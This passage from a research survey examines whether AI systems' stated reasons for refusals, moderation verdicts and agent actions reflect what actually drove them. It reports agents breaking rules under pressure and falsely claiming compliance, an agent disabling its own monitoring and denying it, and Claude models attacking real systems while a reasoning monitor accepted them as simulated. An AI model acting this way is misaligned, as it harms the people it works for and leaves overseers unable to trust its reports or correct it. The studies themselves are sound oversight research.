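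Quotations are also harder to assess when a clause is open to interpretation. In the Bluesky study, Gemma often labelled posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness, while Qwen quoted an exception for crude language that doesn't attack anyone. Two of the researchers independently judged these disagreements. They agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of cases, but on which had made the better decision in only 40%. An accurate quotation can therefore support either verdict, but it doesn't explain why a model applied the definition or the exception.

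### Several reasons for one denial

Even when the rules are clear, an explanation may give a true reason whose removal would not change the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain denials issued by simple programs, which applied rules for matters such as public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. Because a program made each decision, the correct reasons were known. In one case a family had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would have been denied again because it still owned the home.

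The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts about the applicant that are each enough for a denial, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

So C must include at least one fact from every set. In the housing case the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation has to cite both. If the sets were {income, savings} and {income, household size}, citing income would be enough.

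When several reasons applied, the share of explanations that were recourse-valid depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 Claude and GPT models | 92–99% |

Even the Claude and GPT models averaged only 84% when four or more reasons applied. Asking for every applicable rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that started below 90%.

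Checking whether the cited reasons were true could not identify the failures. In cases with several reasons, explanations that cited a true one were no more likely to be recourse-valid than those that did not. AI judges also missed the failures when asked whether the reasons were correct, rating 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated valid from invalid explanations almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97).

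These models were explaining a program's decisions and could see the rules, so the results don't measure self-knowledge. But they show that one clause can substitute for another, as words and internal features can. An overseer who tests a quoted clause by deleting it should therefore also try deleting it together with other clauses.

### Altering what a judge sees

AI judges that grade writing usually apply looser criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges of summaries. Most tests compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The researchers kept the text fixed and changed labels that attributed each summary to a language model or to an older kind of program. In one test, a judge gave a verdict after seeing false labels and could revise it after seeing the true ones.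 The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Verdict with a brief reason | Evidence notes first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 15% |

In the last column, the judge first wrote notes on four criteria, with supporting quotations, and then had to base its scores on those notes alone. The improvement may come partly from ties, since a judge that sees no difference between the summaries has less reason to switch. With the labels hidden, judges that wrote notes first called the summaries equal 82% to 94% of the time, while judges using the ordinary prompt almost never did. The results also have no confidence intervals.

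Asking judges to reason through the same four criteria, without fixing the evidence first, did not help. Their verdicts still changed 76% to 82% of the time. The more orderly rationales also came with more bias toward padded text. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the probability of preferring it rose by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 under the ordinary prompt.

The judges' explanations also changed, even when their verdicts did not. Tapwal and colleagues measured this change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these values are hard to interpret because their formula produces them only when two explanations point in largely opposite directions. Their measure of how often an explanation's wording matched the label varied more between judges. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the other three. Because the researchers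 altered labels and style but not the stated reasons, their tests can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not whether a criterion it cites, such as fluency, had any effect.

An explanation for a job-screening verdict can be convincing but incomplete. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one candidate and rejected another whose résumé differed only in name and pronoun, giving a plausible reason each time. The candidates' identical qualifications can't explain the different verdicts, but a single pair can't establish that the name or pronoun caused them, since verdicts may also vary between runs.

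### Supplying the missing fact

When a model's stated reason for rejecting something is a missing fact, an experimenter can test the reason by supplying the fact and asking again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this method on six open models. The "candidates" were possible answers to factual questions, not job applicants, but the same method could test screening decisions. One question asked which film's director had died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

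Such clear cases were uncommon. The table shows how many questions there were on which only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the option it had rejected.

| Models | Options | Questions | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 4 | about 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, all Qwen-based | 4 | about 310 | 10 | 6 |
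| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 6 | about 550 | 32 | 15 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It remained when Rastogi excluded any one of the three models, but it amounts to just 18 questions, or about 5%. It also weakened among the sentence pairs closest in fluency.

A model's stated reason may be true even if the model doesn't switch. The film might still lose once its profile includes a date, because another director died later. A switch also doesn't prove that the stated reason was the cause. With six options, the model switched to the rejected option after Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to it more often than it switched to an option it hadn't mentioned after the same addition. A similar test of job screening would therefore need a control that adds something irrelevant to the same résumé.

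A much simpler check also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model had reported as missing.

### Grounds for refusal over time

Records of many refusals can reveal inconsistencies that a single explanation does not show. In summer 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. The main grounds they cited were the length of the text, content policy, unverified information and legal risk. GPT-4.1 cited length in 70% of its refusals, while GPT-5 cited it in only 5% and more often gave the other three grounds.

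The models applied these grounds inconsistently. GPT-4.1 described a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long and complex to repeat, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 instances. When the researchers shortened pages that it had refused as too long, it repeated some of them but still called others too long. Length may have contributed to these refusals, but it can't have been enough on its own. Dai and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how the models decide, and regard them as language that models have learned in training to use when refusing.

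A stated reason can also fail to explain why a refusal began when it did. In early September 2025, GPT-5 started refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated. For one of them, it cited "potentially dangerous procedural details". The researchers always used the same version of each page, so those details were already there when GPT-5 repeated it. Either the model or its filters had changed, or the earlier responses were due to chance.

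A model may give a reason for refusing a request in one interface but comply with the same request in another. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model refused in all 15 runs to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations, explaining that a score would lend the claim scientific credibility. Through the programming interface, the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time. The explanation was a good argument for refusing in both places, but it did not predict whether the model would refuse.

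### Verdicts decided by precedents

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the decision mechanism. A simple example is Bluesky's automated system, which applies the self-harm label when an image classifier's self-harm score reaches 0.96. "The score was at least 0.96" is therefore exactly why the label appeared, though it doesn't explain the score.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a system in which past cases vote on each new post. They tested it mainly on posts that stir up hostility between men and women, which often rely on sarcasm and implication. The system works in four steps:

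1. A model called NoteCap extracts the suspicious passages, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
2. A second model converts this summary into numbers, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case.
4. The label with the most votes wins, with average similarity breaking ties. If no case qualifies to vote, a person reviews the post.

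Suppose only three cases are retrieved. Two are high-risk, and their similarities of 0.91 and 0.86 exceed their thresholds of 0.85 and 0.80, so both vote. The third is safe, but its similarity of 0.88 is below its threshold of 0.90, so it doesn't vote. The post receives the high-risk label by two votes to none. The list of votes fully explains this step, and anyone can calculate what would happen if a moderator relabelled or removed a case. By contrast, researchers can only estimate how training examples influenced an ordinary model.

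It is still unclear why the system considers two posts similar and why someone gave the old case its label. Each case in the library includes a written rationale, but the rationale plays no part in the vote. It may explain the earlier decision without identifying what made the new post resemble that case. The precedents can also vary if the extraction step is unstable. When NoteCap extracted the information, the five closest cases never changed between runs, but with GPT-6.1 Sol they changed for 11.6% of safe posts.

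The system adapts well to new rules. A policy change altered the correct labels of 20% of the posts, and the researchers updated the library to match. Average recall, the share of posts in each category that the system labelled correctly, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. But people had to decide how the new policy applied to the old cases, so whoever maintains the library has to do the interpreting that the model would otherwise do.

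The system can apply the wrong precedent to an unfamiliar post if it doesn't detect that the post is unfamiliar. For example, a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it might closely resemble earlier posts that used the insult as an attack. If enough of those earlier cases passed their thresholds, the system would label the new post a violation without sending it to a person. Its list of votes would still show exactly how it reached the wrong verdict.

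## Agents that stop, ask for approval or escalate

A chat model usually decides whether to refuse within a single reply. An agent may take hundreds of actions, such as opening files and running commands, and may decide on a harmful action long before taking it. In one incident that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish a malicious software package, and published it about 1,300 actions later. An overseer who asked for a reason when it published the package would have been asking about a much earlier decision.

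An agent also makes a decision when it goes ahead without asking, but unlike a refusal, that decision may produce no message. For example, an agent that deletes customer records without first asking a manager leaves no message about why it didn't ask. Overseers of agents do have an extra source of evidence in the action record, which is the surrounding software's log of each command the agent issues and each result it receives.

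### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a simple choice between acting and abstaining. An assistant follows a conversation among several people and decides at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide with or without writing out its reasoning. The researchers tested it on 400 moments from artificial conversations. The published error rates imply that only about 38 of these moments called for speaking.

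| Version of Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, no reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Reasoning, rewarded for accuracy | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Reasoning, rewarded for accuracy and faithfulness | 25.4% | 47.4% |

The version with the best overall score gives no reasons. Asking the original model for reasoning changed its decisions drastically, so the reasoning can't explain the decisions it would have made without being asked.

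The faithfulness reward gave 1 point for a correct decision, and 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward and found no measurable gain from the faithfulness reward. Results varied more between training runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. The difference between 39.5% and 47.4% in the table is three moments.

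The reward probably failed because a model could earn it by depending on the presence of a reasoning trace, whatever the trace contained. Replacing the original model's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of its decisions, and keeping only the first half of the real reasoning still changed 27.7%. Much of the change therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time.

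Probes suggest that the model made its decision late. On 196 examples, a probe applied before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664 ± 0.034, hardly better than the 0.631 ± 0.053 of a classifier given only the conversation text. The probe's performance stayed near that text-only level for at least three-quarters of the trace, and reached 0.976 ± 0.045 after the reasoning. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals by the same model, Qwen3-8B, from the first token of the trace. The model may settle refusals earlier than it settled this decision, but the two studies used different examples and controls. Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal when they used complete conversations instead of three-line extracts.

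Mendi and Bent then looked for the stated reason inside the model. Each conversation had one of five labelled reasons for speaking, such as a factual error or a missing definition, and GPT-5 sorted the model's stated reasons into the same categories. The stated reason differed from the label in 82 to 89 cases per model, and in these cases they could test which of the two a probe's answer matched. In the original model, the probe's answer before the reasoning matched the stated reason in 26% of these cases and the label in 35%. After the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 40% and the label in 20%. They infer that the model constructs the stated reason as it writes.

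The evidence for this is weak. By the end of the trace, the probe may be detecting a reason the model has already written down. The model trained for accuracy does not fit the pattern. Its probe matched the stated reason in 51% of cases both before and after the reasoning, though the probe's preference for the stated reason over the label was not statistically significant at either point. The categories are also unreliable, since two people who sorted 120 traces agreed on only 38% of them (kappa 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even if the inference is right, a reason that forms during the reasoning could still be faithful, because the decision seems to form then too.

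### Rules that agents read and then broke

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for a total of 13,968 runs. In one task, an agent had to release a research grant payment that had only one of its two required signatures. The people who could approve an exception were away, and the agent had no tool for contacting them, so it could obey the rule only by stopping and reporting that the task was unfinished.

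The researchers placed the rule either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. They ran each of these tasks with and without pressure to continue. In the runs with pressure, the agent's instructions were not to stop until it had finished, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The table shows how often agents broke the rule.

| Location of the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
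|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to continue, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%.

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of 1,016 violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. An AI judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, also found that simulated purchasing agents usually acknowledged the rule. Across more than 6,000 violations by 12 models, 96% of the stated reasoning mentioned it. As in the poker experiments, a model could state a rule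 and then not follow it.

The purchasing experiments also show that a small addition to the prompt can change whether an agent follows a rule. When a regulation required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash always chose one. It did so only 34% of the time when it was also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Mentioning a rule shows that an agent has noticed it, but is weak evidence that the agent will obey it.

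Careful deliberation is no better as a sign of safety. Lee and colleagues had the judge compare 178 violations under pressure with 180 runs in which the same models, given the same tasks without pressure, stopped. Agents weighed the conflict in writing in 75% of the violations and 61% of the stops. Runs under pressure were longer across the benchmark, with a median of 41 tool calls against 22, so the agents had more opportunity to write about the conflict, and the difference doesn't mean that weighing it leads to violations. The judge gave the same answer about whether the agent weighed the conflict in 19 of the 21 runs it assessed twice, which tests its consistency but not its accuracy.

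The agents' stated reasons can be compared with influences that the researchers controlled. Agents cited the user's goal in 83% of the violations, but the goal was the same in the runs where they stopped, so it can't explain why the outcome changed. They cited the opening instruction to finish in 42% of the violations and the later reminders in 37%, sometimes both. Some differences between paired runs would occur by chance, so pressure can't account for all of them. The published rates imply that agents broke the rule only without pressure in about 83 pairs, compared with 439 pairs in which they broke it only with pressure.

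The location of the rule had a larger average effect than the pressure, but none of the judge's named categories of reasons covers it. Few overseers would expect an agent to write that it broke a rule because the rule was in a document instead of the user's message. In the grant case, Gemma 4 12B noted in its reasoning that an exception was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used the exception anyway. When the user stated the signature rule directly, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six reminders.

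The agents' final reports were often misleading too. Agents falsely reported compliance after 60 of the 178 violations, described the action without calling it a violation after 49, and omitted it after 2. They disclosed the violation after the other 67, usually with a justification. Gemma's report on the grant presented the payment method as following the documentation.

### Promised procedures and action records

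When an agent promises to follow a procedure, it is predicting its own behaviour, much as a chat model does when asked whether it will refuse. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared such promises with action records in experiments totalling 2,031 sessions, mainly with older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In the central example, a user asks an agent to open 50 files one at a time. The agent agrees, then reads them all with one batch command. The measure is simple:

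Compliance gap = share of sessions in which the agent agrees − share in which it follows the procedure

If an agent agrees in nine sessions out of ten and follows the procedure in six, the gap is 30 percentage points. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and followed the procedure in none, a gap of 100 points.

All six main models had a compliance rate of 0% with that prompt, but this result needs caution because Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", which a batch command doesn't clearly violate. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance was 90% to 100% in four of the models, 10% in Llama 3.3 70B and 0% in GPT-4o. The last two results are clearer evidence that models ignore procedures.

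Compliance also depended on the procedure. It averaged 97% when agents had to record a rationale for each decision, but 4% when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. The masking task offered no batch command, so the low figure can't be explained by a shortcut. Shin argues that training rewards what models write but not what they do, which would favour a written rationale over an unseen masking step. The experiments did not vary the training reward, so they don't test this explanation directly.

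Nine people without special expertise read the agents' text but not their action records. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, but someone who distrusted every report would get the same score. In preliminary tests on the same sessions, six AI judges averaged 40% to 53%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three categories. Shin also offers a mathematical argument that text alone cannot reveal the gap. The argument is sound when compliant and non-compliant agents write identical reports, but the AI judges' results suggest that the reports sometimes differ in ways that help tell them apart.

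An action record can establish what the agent did and in what order, which is useful because an agent may misreport its actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring connection and then denied doing so.

The record is much less informative about reasons. In Unfinished-Bench, the judge attributed 37 of the 178 violations to commands that the agent ran as a test or by mistake. The completed actions alone would not distinguish these from deliberate violations. Stops are ambiguous too. gpt-oss-20b used no work tools in 19% of its runs with document rules and no pressure, so some of its apparent obedience was a failure to attempt the task. Neither an action record nor a self-report can show what the agent would have done in different circumstances, which can only be found out by changing the circumstances and running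 the agent again.

### Reconstructing reasons after an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first explained that the models had apparently believed their real targets were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, the company acknowledged that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models said they believed.

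The later investigation combined four kinds of evidence. For Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, they gave these results:

- Written reasoning: the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation, even after finding many real websites.
- Follow-up questions: investigators paused copies of the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers soon after choosing its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that no operator would read the answer (27% compared with 13%).
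- Edited reruns: investigators added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time.
- Internal features: in 19% of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, a tool that translates activations into words indicated that they were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

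The edited reruns are the most informative about the stated reason. Evidence that the target was real did not reduce the attacks, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was probably simulated. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original upload route every time. The model apparently needed near certainty that its target was real before it would stop, which is a much weaker safeguard than its reasoning implied.

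Anthropic also argues that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result in isolation, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system, while the original reasoning clearly did so for only 1% of actions. Some of this difference may have been reasonable, because the original model had been told that it had no internet access. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the 1% figure comes from remarks the original model happened to make. The bias still mattered in practice, because a monitor that read the model's reasoning accepted that the attack was simulated and would have missed the incident.

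Tests gave more support to the other two models' stated reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked significantly less often, so its assumption about permission probably influenced its behaviour. An unreleased research model stopped after recognising a real company's name. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when investigators replaced the name with a fictional one. Recognising the company therefore seems to have mattered, but it was rarely enough to make the model stop. An overseer with only the original transcript would have expected the model to stop far more often.

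Reruns also showed that an instruction can quickly lose its effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. Finding an instruction in the record therefore doesn't establish that it was still influencing the agent several actions later. These tests are limited because the reruns kept the model's earlier misbehaviour in the transcript and investigators relied on AI graders to classify many of the results.

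The research model's assigned target shut down during the test, and the model had no approved way to abandon the task. When investigators changed its instructions to include a command for ending the task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of discovering the shutdown in every rerun. Its original decision to continue may therefore have depended partly on having no approved way to stop. The agents in Unfinished-Bench could stop, but they couldn't ask an approver for permission. An overseer investigating why an agent failed to escalate should first check whether it had a way to do so.

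## Explanation forms compared directly, and their effect on overseers

Researchers usually test one form of explanation at a time, with different models and tasks for each, so a higher score for one form may only mean that its task was easier. In a direct comparison, researchers explain the same model's answers in several ways and give each explanation to the same observer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared token attribution with two kinds of self-report this way, but on reading questions rather than refusals.

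### One observer, several explanations

Hong and Roth had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each about a single passage. GPT-5-mini received the first question, the model's answer and the second question, then predicted the model's answer to the second. It made each prediction with and without an explanation of the first answer. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the right prediction was sometimes that the model would decline to answer.

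For token attribution, the researchers used a Shapley-value method to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the first answer, then put both into a fixed template. The self-reports were either short explanations written after the answer or reasoning traces written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

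| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by an AI | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| After-the-fact explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning trace | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Reasoning traces did best, but the predictor never saw the passage, so an explanation that quoted or summarised it supplied facts the predictor needed, whether or not those facts had influenced the model. In one case, the second question asked for the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". Without the trace, the predictor guessed a date. According to the trace, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which anyone who had read the passage could have reported. With that information, the predictor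 correctly expected no answer.

Swapping traces between models shows that most of the gain came from information about the task. Llama's traces improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2, but some models may be easier to predict than others. Comparing different traces for the same model avoids this problem. Predictions about Llama improved by 24.0 points with its own traces, 22.8 with Qwen's and 19.0 with Mistral's. For each of the three models, the other models' traces gave on average 87% to 94% of the gain from its own. This fits the small drop that Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped explanations between models.

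The result for sentences is also weaker than it appears. The attribution method did select informative sentences, since a randomly chosen one improved predictions about Llama by only 4.5 points. However, the highest-scoring sentence is often the one that contains the answer, and Hong and Roth did not test sentences chosen only because they contain the answer. When they used DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from sentences fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from traces was still 17.9. They also trained a small model, which could read the passages, to imitate the three models' answers. Adding sentence attributions to its training changed its accuracy by −1.0 to +0.2 points.

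An overseer reviewing a refusal normally has the whole request, so quoting a sentence from it would add no new text. Single words might be more useful for refusals than they were here, because knowing that "kill" triggered one refusal could help an overseer predict many others, whereas knowing that "Arthur" mattered to an answer about who patented an engine helps little with the next question.

### Self-reports compared with measured influence

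A more direct check compares the influences a model reports with the influences researchers measure. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, did this for the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B made these decisions on ten datasets. The models also scored how much each field or word had contributed to a decision and proposed edits that would reverse it. The researchers then produced the same kinds of explanation by altering the records many times and recording how the models' decisions changed.

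To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of the records first and tracked how quickly the model's performance fell. Lower results are better because they show that the model relied on those parts. Results stayed below 0.1 for the measured attributions, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 for self-reported field scores and from 0.13 to 0.31 for self-reported word scores. Of the edits to fields that the models proposed, 63% to 81% reversed the decision, compared with 82% to 100% of those found by the researchers' methods.

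Part of this gap follows from the design, because the measured attributions and the test both rely on altering records. One of the methods keeps changing a record until the decision reverses, so its edits were almost certain to pass. The results show that the models' scores poorly predicted the effect of removing a field, but they exaggerate how much better the measured attributions would be at describing an unaltered decision.

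The models' explanations of how they calculated their own scores are harder to excuse. Teofili and colleagues asked each model for this explanation 20 times. GPT-5 most often claimed, falsely, to have run LIME, a standard attribution method that alters an input many times and fits a simple formula to the results. In several answers it said that the numbers were placeholders or came from a rule of thumb. Claude described a rule of thumb from the start and said that it had not run the full method. Llama's explanation changed from one record to the next.

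Even so, self-reports can reduce the work of measurement. The researchers collected the fields or words that a model scored highest under three prompts, then measured the influence of only those that came up most often. The resulting explanations were nearly as good as those from a full search and took much less work to produce. An overseer could similarly ask a model for possible reasons for a refusal and then test only those.

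Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used attribution methods to measure which words of a multiple-choice question influenced a model's answer and which influenced its explanation of that answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions, the two rankings of words had an average correlation of 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a form of integrated gradients.

A low correlation doesn't prove that an explanation is false. A model might need the word "Python" to write a sentence explaining that "kill" made it refuse. The researchers also sampled five explanations of each answer and ranked them by this correlation under each of the two attribution methods. The two rankings had the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree about as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate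 agreement. Training a model to score higher under one method improved its score only a little under the other.

Two measures may identify different causes and both be right. But if an attribution identifies the word "kill" as a cause and the model reports that the wording didn't matter, one of them is wrong, and the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose each measure is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this, and their errors are independent. They are then right 84% of the time when they agree, but when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

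If one measure is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the better one is right in 86% of disagreements. An overseer can know those rates only from experiments in which the real cause was known. Agreement is weaker evidence if the measures share a bias, such as a tendency to pick out alarming words. Replacing "kill" and sending the request again would tell the overseer more than a third imperfect measure would.

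### Whether an explanation improves a decision

An explanation can be accurate and still be no help to an overseer. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues measure its practical value by comparing decisions:

Value = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it

The overseer sees the request and the verdict in both cases, so the explanation gets credit only for improving on what those already allow. The payoff can be simple accuracy, or it can penalise some errors more than others. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much room for improvement there is:

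Room = best possible payoff using the request − payoff from always making the best single choice

Suppose 70 out of 100 refusals are correct. An overseer who accepts them all is right 70 times. If an ideal reasoner with the same information would be right 90 times, there are 20 points of room for improvement. A real overseer might be right 80 times without explanations and 84 times with them, so the explanations are worth 4 points. If the overseer were already right 90 times without explanations, even a perfectly faithful explanation could not help with these decisions.

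Guo and colleagues applied this test to earlier experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI's verdict raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the benefit didn't depend on identifying the right words. The highlighting may have made people read more carefully. In another experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. People had already extracted nearly all the useful information in the explanations.

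Internal features had a small effect in a similar test. An AI model, standing in for a human auditor, had to judge whether another model's training data included toxic comments. Showing it one or two features didn't change its accuracy, but showing it five raised its accuracy by 4 points. An ideal reasoner could have extracted almost all the available information from three features, so the AI auditor left much of it unused.

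The proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from explanations covers only those the overseer could compute from the request and verdict. An overseer who wants to repair a model may not know enough about it to compute them. The refusal of the nurse's request could come from the word "overdose" or from doubt about her claim, and a faithful explanation would show which.

### AI overseers and accounts of checking

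Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, and often give the checking model an account of how the work was done. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such accounts affect five AI overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations met every criterion. The other half broke one, and a customer review that revealed the fault was always visible.

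The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied only the account of the assistant's checking. According to the most elaborate version, the assistant had re-examined a particular criterion. When the recommendation was faulty, this was the criterion it violated. The accounts came from templates, so they were not real reasoning traces. The table covers the half of the 4,551 judgments in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

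| Account of checking | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claimed re-examination | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A more negative criterion means an overseer rejects work more readily. The detailed accounts made the overseers more suspicious and did not persuade them to accept faulty work. Almost all the additional rejections were of correct work, so overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

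There is no good evidence that the accounts made the overseers better at detecting errors. Sensitivity (d′) changed little, but the overseers caught nearly every error even without an account, so they had almost no room to improve. The last two d′ values also depend on a statistical adjustment, because d′ is not finite when the rejection rate is 100%. Accounts of checking could still make less obvious errors harder or easier to detect.

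In a batch of 500 faulty and 500 correct recommendations, adding a detailed account would prevent 7 missed errors and cause 105 more false alarms. The extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The effect was much larger in some overseers than in others. Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by 8 and 11 percentage points, and neither trend was statistically significant.

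The overseers also gave reasons for their decisions, and in about 60% of the 592 false alarms they said they could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, this complaint disappeared, but false alarms fell only to 342. If the missing name had been the sole cause whenever an overseer cited it, false alarms should have fallen by about 355, not 250. The overseers would apparently have raised some of those false alarms anyway, for another reason. Even with the names added, the three overseers other than Claude raised more false alarms when the account was more detailed.

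By contrast, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations can mislead AI judges that handle both images and text. The question an overseer is asked also matters. In Arunkumar V's tests of denial explanations, asking whether acting on an explanation would work, instead of whether its reasons were correct, greatly improved the ratings of two AI judges but helped a third much less (AUROC 0.67).

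### People who report and moderate content

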